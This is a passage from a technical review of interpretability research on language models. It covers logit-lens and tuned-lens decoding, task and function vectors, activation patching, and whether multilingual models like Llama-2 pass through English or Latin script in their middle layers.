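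However, the query word does not always appear. GPT-2 Medium gave the right nationality for 73 percent of names and the right official language for 71 percent of countries, but the query word hardly rose in either task. Merullo and colleagues conclude that the pattern is limited to one-to-one relations, since many people share a nationality. Yet noun plurals, which they class as one-to-one, mostly failed to show the pattern too. A model can evidently reach a correct answer without a stage where the lens shows the query word.

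### Moving one update to another prompt

In the Poland example, the change to "Warsaw" comes from the vector that the MLP at layer 19 adds. Merullo and colleagues tested whether that vector would also map other countries to their capitals. They ran GPT-2 Medium on nonsense such as "table mug free China", repeated and cut off where "China" should come next. They replaced the MLP outputs from layer 18 or 19 through the final layer with the vector from the Poland prompt. The nonsense text contains no cue for a capital, so a rise in "Beijing" must come from the vector. They did the same with vectors from the other two tasks.

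| Task | Expected word ranked first | No real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 21.3% | 37% |
| Lower case to capital letter | 53.5% | 4% |
| Present to past tense | 7.8% | 19% |

In the remaining cases, the vector had some effect but did not put the right word first. For countries, the average rank of the capital improved from about tenth to third. This average is based on reciprocal ranks (1 for first place, 1/2 for second), so high ranks count most. The capitals that did not reach first place averaged about seventh by the same measure. On GPT-J, the capital-letter vector worked well, but the other two had weak effects.

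Merullo and colleagues compare the result to older word-embedding models, in which subtracting "Poland" from "Warsaw" and adding "China" gives a vector close to "Beijing". The comparison also shows what a fixed update cannot do. Let x be the hidden state before the update, o the added vector, and w_B and w_M the unembedding rows for "Beijing" and "Moscow". Apart from a scale factor and anything later attention adds, "Beijing" outscores "Moscow" by

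(w_B − w_M) · x + (w_B − w_M) · o

The second term is the same whether the text names China or Russia. The vector can raise capitals as a group, but only x can determine which capital comes first. In the state that decodes to "China", "Beijing" must therefore already rank above other capitals, at least where the intervention succeeds. Ranking only the capitals at that layer might reveal the answer several layers before it becomes the top token. This account also fits one kind of failure, in which the intervention produced "Vienna", the wrong capital, after "Armenia".

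Demonstrations may matter here mainly because they show the form of the answer. When Merullo and colleagues asked for Poland's capital without a demonstration, GPT-2 Medium still decoded to "Poland" for five late layers, then to "The", the start of a full sentence. Inserting the capital vector raised accuracy on such prompts from 5.6 to 33.0 percent.

### Answers that the model can copy

The sequence changes when the prompt contains the answer. When Merullo and colleagues added the sentence "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" to the same question, GPT-2 Medium decoded to "Warsaw" from layer 16, without first decoding to "Poland". The averages for the query word and the answer also no longer crossed. Copied answers do not always become readable this early, though, and the repeated "plasma" in the largest GPT-2 became readable later.

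Merullo and colleagues then removed MLPs, starting from the last layer and working down. In BLOOM, removing 24 MLPs lowered accuracy on the coloured-object puzzles by 73 points, to 1 percent, when the answer needed a capital letter. When the demonstration used lower case, so the model could copy the colour as written, accuracy fell by only 17 points. Other models and the capitals task showed the same contrast. Merullo and colleagues conclude that late MLPs retrieve stored knowledge, while attention copies from the prompt.

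The coloured-object result is weaker evidence about stored facts than the capital-cities result, because a model that finds the right colour but writes "brown" instead of "Brown" scores zero. The 73-point loss may therefore reflect capitalization rather than memory. A further test on GPT-2 Medium supports this reading. With its late MLPs removed, the model answered 4.5 percent of the capital-letter puzzles correctly. Replacing the MLPs with the capital-letter vector raised this to 29.5 percent, compared with 41 percent for the intact model.

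### Testing for the task before the answer

If the lens shows neither the query word nor the answer at some layer, the state may still encode what the demonstrations ask for. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested this by moving a state from a prompt with demonstrations to one without them:

1. They gave the model demonstrations such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green", followed by a dummy query, "Plum →".
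2. They saved the hidden state at the last arrow after some layer. This state is the task vector.
3. They ran the model on the real query alone, "Corn →", and replaced the state at its arrow with the saved one.

The saved state cannot contain the answer "Yellow", because "Corn" was not in the first run's prompt. If the model still outputs "Yellow" in the second run, where the prompt has no demonstrations, the information about the task must have come from the saved state.

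Across 18 tasks with single-token answers, this procedure kept about 80 to 90 percent of ordinary few-shot accuracy. Without the patch, the bare query gave only 10 to 20 percent. The models were versions of LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, and the researchers chose the best layer for each on separate data. Patching worked best at a middle layer. A state from a much later layer would probably carry the answer to the dummy query.

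In a second test, the prompt kept its demonstrations, but the vector came from a different task. The vector largely overrode the demonstrations, even though the later layers could still attend to them. When the demonstrations showed the past tense and the vector came from prompts for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95 percent of the time. With next-letter demonstrations and a capital-letter vector, its answer matched the vector's task 77 percent of the time.

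An experimenter needs two accuracies at each layer to find where the state carries the task but the answer is not yet readable. *From Compression to Expression* (2025) defines them as task-vector accuracy, measured with the patching procedure, and early-exit accuracy, measured by decoding the layer directly. At the layers in question, task-vector accuracy is high and early-exit accuracy is near zero.

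### Building a task from attention heads

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry the task. They averaged each head's output at the answer position over many prompts for one task. They then shuffled the demonstrations' answers, so that the prompt no longer showed a consistent mapping, and replaced one head's output with its average. The head's effect is

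p(correct answer, with the head replaced) − p(correct answer, without the change)

They ranked the heads by this effect over many tasks. A task's function vector is the sum of the top heads' average outputs for that task. For GPT-J, they used ten heads, which attend mostly to the demonstrations' outputs. A function vector is added to the hidden state, whereas a task vector replaces it. Averaging over prompts also removes most of what is specific to any one answer.

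The table shows average accuracy in percent over six tasks, including capitals, antonyms and past tense. The vector was added about a third of the way through the network. The table covers only queries that the model answered correctly when given ten ordinary demonstrations.

| Model | Shuffled answers | With vector | No demonstrations | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 57.5 |
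| GPT-NeoX | 32.5 | 90.7 | 6.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3 | 96.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |

The vectors lose most of their effect when added in late layers, so the model evidently needs further layers to turn the task into an answer. It also matters which token the vector comes from. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) extracted function vectors from different tokens of eight-shot prompts and found that they tended to work only when they came from the key colons.

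The vectors themselves decode to both possible answers and words that describe the task. For the capitals task, GPT-J's function vector decodes to "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid", and its past-tense vector decodes to words such as "received" and "changed". Hendel and colleagues found "Paris", "capital" and "cities" among the top tokens of LLaMA 13B's task vector for capitals. So if a middle layer decodes to "Moscow" after a question about Poland, the token may show only that the task calls for a capital, not that the model considered Moscow as the answer.

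The decoded words also poorly predict how well a vector works. Todd and colleagues built substitute vectors that closely matched the original vectors' probabilities for the 100 most probable tokens. Without demonstrations, accuracy fell from 48.2 percent with the original vector to 4.8 percent with the substitute on antonyms, and from 83.2 to 58.1 percent on capitals. Matching probabilities across the whole vocabulary raised accuracy on antonyms to 39.6 percent but lowered it further on capitals, to 29.0 percent. Later layers must use properties of the vector that are hardly visible in its decoded tokens.

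### When a vector works but the lens shows nothing

*Steerable but Not Decodable* compares function vectors and the logit lens on 12 tasks in six models. In 10 of the 72 combinations, a function vector produced correct answers although the logit lens found almost none. The largest gap on the capitals task was in Llama-3.1-8B. A vector added at layer 4 reached 88 percent accuracy with the best prompt wording, but the lens had the right token among its top ten for at most 5.6 percent of queries at any layer.

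Much of this gap may come from the scoring. The lens figure comes from prompts without demonstrations or a vector, on which the model answered only 8 percent of queries correctly. The criteria also differ, since the lens score requires the answer's *first token* to be among the top ten, while the vector score requires the answer to appear anywhere in the next five tokens.

Adding the vector to the same model raised the lens figure to only 7.8 percent, even at the best later layer. If those layers include the last, where the lens reproduces the model's output, most of the successful answers cannot have begun with the token the lens score required. The model may have written a line break or a few other words first. We could then infer little from the result about whether the middle layers held the capital.

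The gap has a different explanation in 5 of the 10 cases, where a small neural network trained on the hidden states recovered answers. The information was present in those cases, but in a form that the unembedding matrix could not decode. In Mistral's instruction-tuned model, adding the vector for object colours raised the lens's top-ten accuracy from 1 to 92 percent, but in Llama the vector mostly did not make the answer readable.

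### Thirty-six models

The original studies of task and function vectors covered only a few model families. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on 11 word-mapping tasks, including translation. For each model-task pair, the researchers compared the best accuracy with a vector and no demonstrations to the accuracy with five demonstrations. The table shows how many pairs reached a given share of the five-shot accuracy.

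| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | At least 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, usual settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Even these figures are optimistic, because the researchers chose the best layer for each combination and, in the second row, also the best number of heads and strength. A few heads carried the task only in some cases. For capitals in Mistral-7B-v0.3, the function vector had no effect until it included 128 heads, an eighth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512.

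A working task vector is good evidence that a state carries the task. Failure is only weak evidence that the task is absent, because the model may spread the task over several layers or token positions, and a vector added at one point would then not be enough. Da Silva and colleagues looked at architecture and training to explain why task vectors fail in some models, but found no clear pattern. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven of the models they tested that had at least 13 billion parameters.

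They also tested DoLa, a method that uses the logit lens to change a model's answers. DoLa selects an early layer P whose decoded distribution differs most from the final one and scores each sufficiently probable token x by

log(p_L(x) / p_P(x))

DoLa favors tokens whose probability grows between an earlier layer and the final one, on the theory that later layers add factual knowledge. With six demonstrations on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, DoLa raised the original Llama 7B's accuracy in picking the one true answer from 26 to 32 percent. Of the nine other models, one (Pythia-6.9B) improved, five stayed the same and three got worse.

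Da Silva and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the decoded layers. In the models they plotted, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers were both low until they began to rise at the same layer, much as right and wrong answer letters do in multiple-choice tests. DoLa's preference for answer a over answer b is

log(p_L(a) / p_L(b)) − log(p_P(a) / p_P(b))

If the early layer gives both answers about the same small probability, the second term is near zero and the final layer still determines how the answers rank. If the two small probabilities differ for reasons unrelated to truth, the subtraction only adds noise.

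### Answers of several tokens

Most of these studies use one-token answers or score only the first token. Gupta and colleagues decoded every token of longer answers in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, which also contains the four-shot study of fixed options. Their prompts came from MQuAKE, a collection of facts, and had no demonstrations. For example, the prompt "The Statue of Liberty is located in" had the answer "New York City". They included only correct answers and used the tuned lens to find the earliest layer at which each token reached a given rank.

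In Pythia-6.9B, the first token of a three-token answer emerged around layer 27 on average, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Single-token answers emerged around layer 15. The researchers conclude that starting a long answer takes more computation than continuing it.

The three layers come from separate passes through the network. The model first produces "New", then predicts "York" from an input that includes "New", and so on. "City" at layer 12 is therefore not evidence that the model computed the end of the answer before its beginning. When the model predicts "City", its input already reads "The Statue of Liberty is located in New York", and the next word requires little knowledge of the statue. The tuned lens has also learned such common continuations from ordinary text, which could make them readable even earlier.

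The averages also come from different sets of prompts. For Pythia-6.9B, Gupta and colleagues list 409 prompts for the first token of three-token answers, 846 for the second and 924 for the third, so at least 515 of the prompts in the third-token average are missing from the first-token average. Comparing the three layers within the same answers would show how much of the difference between the averages comes from using different prompts.

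For wrong answers, Gupta and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 2.5, to judge whether the text was a factual answer and where it ended. The first token still emerged later than the second in two-token answers, and later than the third in three-token answers. But the first token of a multi-token answer no longer took more layers than a single-token answer. The late start of long answers may therefore depend on which facts a model gets right, not only on answer length.

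### What a first-token score misses

The probability of a three-token answer is a product:

p(t_1, t_2, t_3) = p(t_1) × p(t_2 | t_1) × p(t_3 | t_1, t_2)

The probability of a multi-token answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on the prompt and the preceding tokens. A first-token score measures only the first of these probabilities. For example, if a model assigns 0.6 to "New", then 0.5 to "York" and 0.9 to "City", the first-token score is 0.6, but the full answer has a probability of 0.27. The answer also counts as correct under first-token scoring even if the model would have continued "New" with "Delhi".

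The same problem can hide the change from query to answer. Merullo and colleagues left out verbs whose present and past forms begin with the same token, because the first token would be the same whether or not the model had changed the tense. They also found that the capital-letter vector worked less well when the capitalized word split into several tokens. "Purple", for example, becomes "Pur" and "ple", so the vector has to promote "Pur", which also begins many other words.

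*When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) uses an even looser scoring rule, which accepts a next token if it begins with the first three letters of the expected answer, ignoring case. For example, "war" counts as correct for "Warsaw". On a task that asks the model to capitalize a word, repeating the word in lower case would also count as correct.

Token boundaries can also distort comparisons of depth. In Gupta and colleagues' Pythia results, single-token answers appeared about ten layers before the first tokens of longer ones. If one model's tokenizer keeps a city's name whole and another's splits it, a study that decodes only the first token could find different depths even if both models retrieved the city at the same point. Comparing only names that both tokenizers keep whole would avoid this, but it would skew the sample toward common names. To study the other names, an experimenter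 can supply the correct earlier tokens and decode the state at each one, although the model might not have produced those tokens itself.

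## Few-shot translation and the language of the middle layers

Word translation is also a mapping with open answers, but each answer has counterparts in other languages. When a model translates the French "fleur" into Chinese, an experimenter can check whether a layer decodes to the Chinese word, the English "flower" or neither. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) used such prompts to test whether a model trained mostly on English text passes through English on the way to another language.

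### Four translated words and a fifth

Llama-2's training text was 89.7 percent English and 0.13 percent Chinese, though the Chinese part still came to 2.6 billion tokens. Wendler and colleagues studied all three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and 32, 40 and 80 layers. Their translation prompts have four demonstrations and a query:

```
Français: "montagne" - 中文: "山"
Français: "vertu" - 中文: "德"
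Français: "neige" - 中文: "雪"
Français: "siège" - 中文: "座"
Français: "fleur" - 中文: "
```

"中文" means "Chinese", and the correct answer is "花". The answer position is the opening quotation mark at the end, so the next token should begin the answer.

In the repetition task, both sides of each line are in the same language, and the model only has to copy the last word. In the cloze task, it fills a gap in a sentence after two demonstrations. An English query might describe an animal that gives milk and leave out the word "cow".

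Each answer had to be obvious and belong to one identifiable language. Many tokens fail the second condition. For example, "an" occurs in English, French and German. Chinese words were easier to use because many of them are single tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary. Wendler and colleagues found 139 such words whose English translation is also a single token. For translation into Chinese, they combined German, French and Russian source words into 353 prompts.

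They also ran the tasks with 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words, after removing those that begin with the same token as their English translation. For example, they removed the French "photographier" because it shares "photo" with "photograph".

### Scoring a language by first tokens

When an answer is a single token, a language's score at a layer is simply the decoded probability of that token. Other answers can begin with several different tokens, so Wendler and colleagues add up their probabilities:

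s_ℓ(a) = Σ p_ℓ(t), summed over all tokens t in Start(w_a)

Here w_a is the answer in language a, and Start(w_a) is the set of tokens that can begin it, with or without a leading space. For "flower", the set includes "f", "fl" and "flow". Llama-2 can also write a Chinese character as a series of bytes, so the set for "花" contains the character and its first byte.

The sum includes different ways of splitting the answer into tokens, but it also includes tokens that could begin other words. "F" also begins "fish" and "France", and about 4,000 other characters share the first byte of "花". A low total over all languages shows that the layer does not yet favour the answer in any of them.

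Dividing each score by that total hides this, as a label-restricted score does. An early layer might give every token the same probability. If eight tokens can begin the English answer and two can begin the Chinese one, the normalized scores are 0.8 and 0.2, even though the layer makes no prediction. A vocabulary built mainly from English text probably has more tokens that can begin an English word than a Chinese one, so normalizing would tend to favour English in such layers.

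A language can also score too low if the experimenter lists only one of several correct words. For example, the French word for "shop" can be "magasin", "boutique" or "commerce". Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, therefore add synonyms from a multilingual dictionary.

The first token of an answer cannot identify its language if the answer in another language starts with the same token. For example, "principle" is "原則" in Japanese and "原则" in simplified Chinese, which share their first character. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, instead multiply the decoded probabilities of all the answer's tokens, so the products for these two words differ only in their second factor.

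### English first, Chinese last

In the translation and cloze tasks, all three sizes of Llama-2 showed the same pattern. Neither the Chinese answer nor its English counterpart had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The probability of the English answer then rose sharply around the middle and declined, while that of the Chinese answer grew slowly, overtook the English and jumped in the last five layers.

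The entropy of the whole distribution was around 14 bits in the first half of the layers, close to the maximum of about 15 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and fell steeply as the probability of English rose. In the 70-billion-parameter model, English led from layer 41 to 70, with an entropy of only 1 to 2 bits. The lens's predictions at those layers were therefore concentrated, and English's lead was more than a difference between improbable words.

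The pattern also held for German, French and Russian answers, and for Mistral-7B. The exception was repetition in Chinese, where the probability of the Chinese word rose together with that of the English word or faster. Wendler and colleagues suggest that tokenization explains this, since a word with its own token may need less of a detour through English. All their Chinese words are single tokens, compared with 55 percent of the French, 43 percent of the German and 13 percent of the Russian words.

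Their test of Estonian counts against that explanation. Only one of 99 Estonian words was a single token, yet when Llama-2-7B repeated Estonian words, Estonian overtook English in the middle layers, much as Chinese did. When it translated into Estonian, English came first as usual. Copying itself may explain the difference, since attention can bring a word from the prompt to the answer position without the model translating it. GPT-2 Medium likewise decoded early to a capital city that the prompt had already named. But copying cannot be the whole explanation, because English still came first when the model repeated German, French or Russian words, though less clearly than in the other tasks.

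### Translation through English, or a concept nearer to English

The model may be translating "fleur" into "flower" and then "flower" into "花". Wendler and colleagues prefer the interpretation that the middle layers represent the concept of a flower in a form that belongs to no language. They think this form is closer to the English word because the model was trained on so much English.

A toy model shows why the logit lens cannot distinguish between them. Each state has three numbers. The first is the strength of the meaning "flower", the second is negative for English and positive for Chinese, and the third marks that the prompt requires Chinese. The unembedding row for "flower" is (3, −1, 0) and the row for "花" is (2, 1, 0), so the meaning raises the logit of the English word more.

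| State | What it represents | Score of "flower" | Score of "花" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1, 1) | The English word | 7 | 3 |
| (2, 0, 1) | The concept, with no language | 6 | 4 |
| (2, 2, 1) | The Chinese word | 4 | 6 |

"Flower" ranks first in the top two rows, although only one of those states contains anything specifically English. The third number doesn't affect the scores, because both unembedding rows have a zero there, but later layers can still use it to move the state towards Chinese.

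Wendler and colleagues looked for such hidden content by measuring how closely a state points towards tokens of any kind. They call this token energy and define its square as

E(h)² = (mean of cos²(h, w_t) over all tokens t) / (mean of cos²(w_s, w_t) over all pairs of tokens s and t)

where w_t is a token's row in the unembedding matrix. A value of 1 means that the state lies as close to the token rows as they typically lie to one another. When the 70-billion-parameter model translated into Chinese, the energy stayed at about 0.2 until layer 70, then rose to 0.3 as Chinese took over.

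So while English led, most of the state pointed in directions that contribute little to any token's score. This is equally consistent with the state holding a concept or an English word, along with much information about the context and the target language, because the measure does not identify what the rest of the state contains. The energy was also about as low in the first half of the network, where the answer did not appear in the lens output.

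The researchers also plotted the model's path through the layers on a two-dimensional map that placed states near the tokens they made probable. When the model translated German into Chinese, the paths passed a cluster of English words before reaching the Chinese ones. The map adds little independent evidence because its distances come from the same logit-lens probabilities.

### Why a tuned lens can hide the English stage

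Wendler and colleagues decided against the tuned lens because training would "optimize away" the signal they were looking for. The lens is trained to match the model's final output, so it can learn to turn a middle state into Chinese even when the state lies closer to English.

In the toy model, a tuned lens could take the state (2, 0, 1) and add twice its third number to its second, giving (2, 2, 1), which decodes to "花". The lens would learn this step if states with such a marker usually led to Chinese text. Its output would be a fair prediction, since the state contains the information that the answer should be Chinese. But it would not show that the model's own unembedding matrix favours "flower" at this layer.

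How far this happens should depend on the text used to train the lens. A lens fitted to many languages in equal amounts would be much more likely to learn the step from the marker to Chinese words than one fitted only to English passages.

### Moving states between translation prompts

Dumas and colleagues used activation patching to test what the middle states contain. Llama-2-7B translated a word such as "book" from German into Italian in one run, and a different word, such as "lemon", from French into Chinese in another. Each prompt had five demonstrations. The researchers copied the state at the answer position from the Italian run into the Chinese run, one layer at a time.

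| Layer of the copied state | Most probable output |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

From layer 12 onward, the copied state was enough to make the model answer in Italian. Wendler and colleagues saw English words emerge only around the middle of the network, at about layer 16 in a model of this size. The state can therefore already determine that the answer will be in Italian when the logit lens shows an English word, just as the third number in the toy model determines that the answer will be in Chinese.

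In a second experiment, the researchers took the states at the last token of the word to be translated and averaged them over five prompts, which contained the same word in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. When they inserted this average into a prompt for translation from French to Chinese, the correct Chinese word became more probable than with a state from a single prompt. If each language had its own version of the concept, averaging should have interfered with the translation. Averaging over different demonstrations in the same pair of languages did not produce this gain. Six other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B, also did better with the average over languages.

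This is good evidence that the languages share a representation, but weaker evidence that the representation is free of English. If the model translated every source word into English, the five states would also share English content, which would survive the averaging.

Word order provides a sharper test of whether models translate through English. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) gave models one translated sentence as a demonstration and a second to complete. The German "roten Apfel" becomes "pomme rouge" in French, with the noun first. Just before that noun, the middle layers of Llama 3 8B favoured the English "apple" over "red". In translation from French to German, where the adjective comes first, they favoured the English adjective. A model that first composed the English phrase "red apple" would favour "red" in both cases. The result is evidence against translation through complete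 English phrases, but the model could still translate through English one word at a time.

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, applied patching to whole sentences. They gave Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, five-shot prompts for language pairs that it translates well and for others that it translates badly, and copied the answer-position state from a good translation into a poor one. When the good translation was into English, a state from layer 16 switched most outputs to English. A state from an unrelated sentence worked just as well, so the patch supplied only the language. Content began to transfer at layer 17, where the state from the same sentence beat the state from an unrelated one by 4.43 points of chrF++, a score for overlap with a reference translation, compared with only 0.43 at layer 16.

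Other target languages mostly transferred later, at layers 22 to 24, and less completely. Patches meant to switch the output from Khmer to Chinese succeeded in at most 44 percent of cases, and patches between Swedish and Norwegian, in either direction, succeeded in at most 12 percent. Qian and Scherrer conclude that an English default comes first, then the content, then the actual target language. They found the same order in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

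However, the early English signal came from runs whose correct output was English. The patches show that English is easy to impose from layer 16, but they don't quite show that a translation from French to Chinese contains an English stage. The late transfer of other languages also seems to conflict with the Italian answers that Dumas and colleagues obtained from layer 12. Scoring may explain part of this conflict. Dumas and colleagues scored only the first token, while Qian and Scherrer scored the whole output, and after the first word the model can use the language name in the prompt again.

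### Models that learned from less English

If the English stage comes from the training text, a model trained on a different mix of languages should behave differently. Zhong and colleagues compared three models of 13 billion parameters: Llama-2; Swallow, which is Llama-2 trained further on mostly Japanese text; and LLM-jp, trained on equal amounts of English and Japanese. They used 166 words and phrases in four languages, with four demonstrations for translation and repetition.

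When the answer was in Japanese, Llama-2's middle layers again produced English. Swallow's middle layers gave noticeable probability to Japanese, and LLM-jp's showed hardly any English when the model repeated Japanese words or filled gaps in Japanese sentences. When the answer was in French or Chinese, LLM-jp's middle layers showed both of its main languages, with English more probable for French answers and Japanese more probable for Chinese ones.

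These results fit the idea of a concept whose nearest words depend on the model's training text, but a further test complicates that idea. Zhong and colleagues asked questions whose answers differ between cultures, such as the month when the school year starts in Japan, which is April. The middle layers tended to give an answer that suits the culture of the model's main language, before later layers gave the one that suits the culture in the question. If the middle layers held the right concept and only its label were English, the content of the answer would not change between layers. However, the set of questions was small, and the early answer may have been the most common one in the training text.

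Some models show no English stage. *Getting More from Less* (2024) found no English in the middle layers of Qwen1.5, a model family not centred on English. *Separating Syntax from Language* found none in mGPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on a balanced mix of languages. The logit lens may have found no English because it works badly on these models, as it does on GPT-Neo, so these results are weaker evidence than the readable Japanese words it found in LLM-jp.

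### Three probes on the same hidden states

Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, asked whether the logit lens, a tuned lens and a probe that decodes no tokens would assign the same language to the same layer. They tested up to 12 models, from GPT-2 to the multilingual Apertus-8B, and up to 27 languages.

The last of these is a Gaussian mixture. For each layer and language, the researchers took hidden states from up to 100 texts and fitted a bell-shaped distribution to them, with its own centre and spread. A new state h then gets the probabilities

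q(a) = N(h; μ_a, Σ_a) / Σ_b N(h; μ_b, Σ_b)

where N is the Gaussian density, μ_a and Σ_a are the centre and spread for language a, and the sum runs over all candidate languages. The probe therefore measures which language's typical states h resembles.

For few-shot prompts with known answers, Bayazit and colleagues used the summed first-token score and normalized it when they needed a distribution over languages. Wendler and colleagues had removed words whose first token is the same in English and the target language, but Bayazit and colleagues kept them. For these words, the same probability counts toward both languages.

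They summarized each distribution q with four measures:

- **Entropy** here measures the spread over languages instead of tokens.
- **Dominance** is the largest single value of q.
- **Pivot rate** is the share of prompts on which the leading language is not the task's language.
- **Agreement** is the share of prompts on which two probes have the same leading language.

Suppose three probes give these results for one state in a translation from Turkish to French. The numbers are invented.

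| Probe | Turkish | French | English | Entropy (bits) | Dominance | Pivot from French? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.30 | 0.6 | yes |
| Tuned lens | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.8 | no |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.49 | 0.5 | yes |

Each probe gives a different leading language. Two of the results count as pivots, but for different reasons, because the Gaussian mixture's prediction has moved only to the source language. If Turkish were the reference, the tuned lens would show a pivot and the Gaussian mixture would not. A pivot rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the reference language and which language the prediction moved to.

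### Translation, copying and gaps in sentences

Bayazit and colleagues first repeated the tasks with known answers on three models, using the logit lens and the first-token score. They used 16,146 prompts for translation, 414 for copying and 414 for cloze. The translation and copying prompts each contained four demonstrations, and the cloze prompts contained two.

Copying gave the clearest result, with high probabilities for the right language in the late layers. In the cloze task, the peaks were lower and probability was spread across more languages, especially in Llama-2 and Aya-23. This makes sense, because the model has to find the word as well as its form in the right language.

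The amount of English varied with the model. The table compares translations in which neither the source nor the target was English. Its second column gives accuracy on INCLUDE, a set of exam questions in many languages. The researchers used this accuracy as a rough measure of how multilingual a model is.

| Model | Accuracy on INCLUDE | English in translations between other languages |
|---|---|---|
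| Llama-2-7B | 27.7% | Often fairly probable across the layers |
| Aya-23-8B | 40.1% | Weaker |
| Apertus-8B | 53.1% | Weakest, and the target language rises earlier |

### The logit lens finds more English

Bayazit and colleagues compared all three probes on ordinary text and exam questions, without translated examples, so the comparison only indirectly concerns few-shot translation. Because there were no known answers to score, they decoded a middle layer repeatedly to produce a short continuation, then used a program called GlotLID to identify its language. The exam questions were in ten languages other than English.

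In the later half of the layers, the logit lens gave English much more probability than the other two probes did, and more than the first-token score had given it on the translation prompts. The tuned lens shifted probability to the language of the question and left little for any other. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that it partly obscures the evidence in the middle layers by shifting its predictions towards the final output, as Wendler and colleagues had feared. They had trained the lens on equal amounts of web text in 27 languages, which should have taught it well how middle states lead to output in each language.

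The Gaussian mixture also favoured the question's language over English. This probe and the logit lens differed most in models of moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama-3.1-8B, and in layers 50 to 75 percent of the way through the model. In Apertus, both probes detected little English in the late layers.

Some models were exceptions to those averages. In Aya-23, the Gaussian mixture's leading language was often English for part of the network, then returned to the question's language. In Llama-2, it moved to English on some prompts and to other languages on others. In Apertus, it often moved away from the question's language but hardly ever to English. Both the Gaussian mixture and the logit lens can therefore show a preference for English, though the logit lens shows it more widely.

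Varying the subject of the questions and the list of candidate languages changed the results only modestly. Instruction tuning also made little difference, although the researchers had expected it to increase the share of English. In Apertus, the results from both the Gaussian mixture and the logit lens changed sharply between about 20 and 40 percent of the way through training. After that, one language dominated the late layers, but the two probes still seldom agreed on which one.

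### How to read the disagreement

The probes measure different properties of a hidden state. The logit lens gives the language of the tokens it decodes. The Gaussian mixture compares the state with states from texts in each language, which reflect everything that varies with the language, including the script and the words already read. A state in the middle of a Turkish question may resemble other Turkish states mainly because the preceding words are Turkish, and it could do so even if the model had just found the next word in English.

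The disagreement is therefore strong evidence against treating either result as *the* language of a layer. Anyone who claims that a model works in English should at least name the probe that found the English. But the disagreement does not show that the Gaussian mixture is more accurate, or that the English tokens are an artefact, because both descriptions can be true of the same state. Bayazit and colleagues point out that nobody can observe the true internal language directly, and they did not test any of the probes with interventions.

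Each probe also has weaknesses. A Gaussian mixture with many dimensions can be overconfident because small differences add up across them. If 500 dimensions each favour Turkish over English by 0.02 nats, the total is 10 nats, or odds of about 22,000 to 1. With the logit lens, even a garbled continuation from a middle layer has to be labelled as one of the candidate languages. If GlotLID tends to label odd Latin-script fragments as English, the share of English will be too high. Bayazit and colleagues note that some models' logit-lens continuations were hard to interpret, but did not measure this effect.

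The patching results are useful here because they do not depend on assigning a language to a state. In Llama-2-7B, the state at the answer position could already determine Italian output by layer 12. This is consistent with both early decoding of the target language by the tuned lens and the appearance of English words in the logit lens a few layers later.

### Latin letters on the way to another script

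Many languages can be written in more than one script, so researchers can distinguish a model's preference for English from a preference for Latin letters. *RomanLens* (Saji, Husain and colleagues, 2025) used few-shot prompts for translation, repetition and cloze tasks in languages such as Hindi and Georgian. When Llama-2-7B translated the French "porte" into Hindi, layers 20 to 29 sometimes decoded to pieces of "darwaza", the Hindi word for "door" in Latin letters. The final layers gave the same word in Devanagari, the usual Hindi script. Following Wendler and colleagues' reasoning, the researchers avoided the tuned lens because it might replace these romanized pieces with the final script.

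Romanized pieces can also distort the first-token score. "Door" and the Hindi "darwaza" both begin with "d", so a decoded "d" would count as English even if it was the start of the Hindi word. A study that tracks only English and the target script would therefore miss the romanized stage and might report part of it as English.

*The Latin Substrate* tested transliteration instead of translation. Each prompt gave five examples of words rewritten from one script to another. When Llama-2-13B rewrote the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari, the middle and upper layers decoded to "ka", "adu" and "va", which together spell the word's sound, "kaduva". None of these is an English translation, and the task can be done without knowing the word's meaning.

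The study measured how often this happens as the share of generation steps at which a romanized piece had a decoded probability above 0.1. With about 130 Malayalam words, such pieces appeared in the upper layers for all five target scripts, including Greek and Arabic, and in all five models. They appeared more often than Saji and colleagues had found in translation, repetition and cloze tasks. The threshold is lenient, and the study follows the measure of Saji and colleagues, who accept any part of the romanized word in the middle of an answer, so some matches may be short fragments that fit many words.

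These results do not fully fit either account of Llama-2. A romanized Malayalam word is not English, and it is also more specific than a concept because it records how the word sounds in one language. For answers in other scripts, the apparent preference for English may partly be a more general preference for Latin letters. That cannot explain why Llama-2 showed English before French and German answers, which use the same letters.

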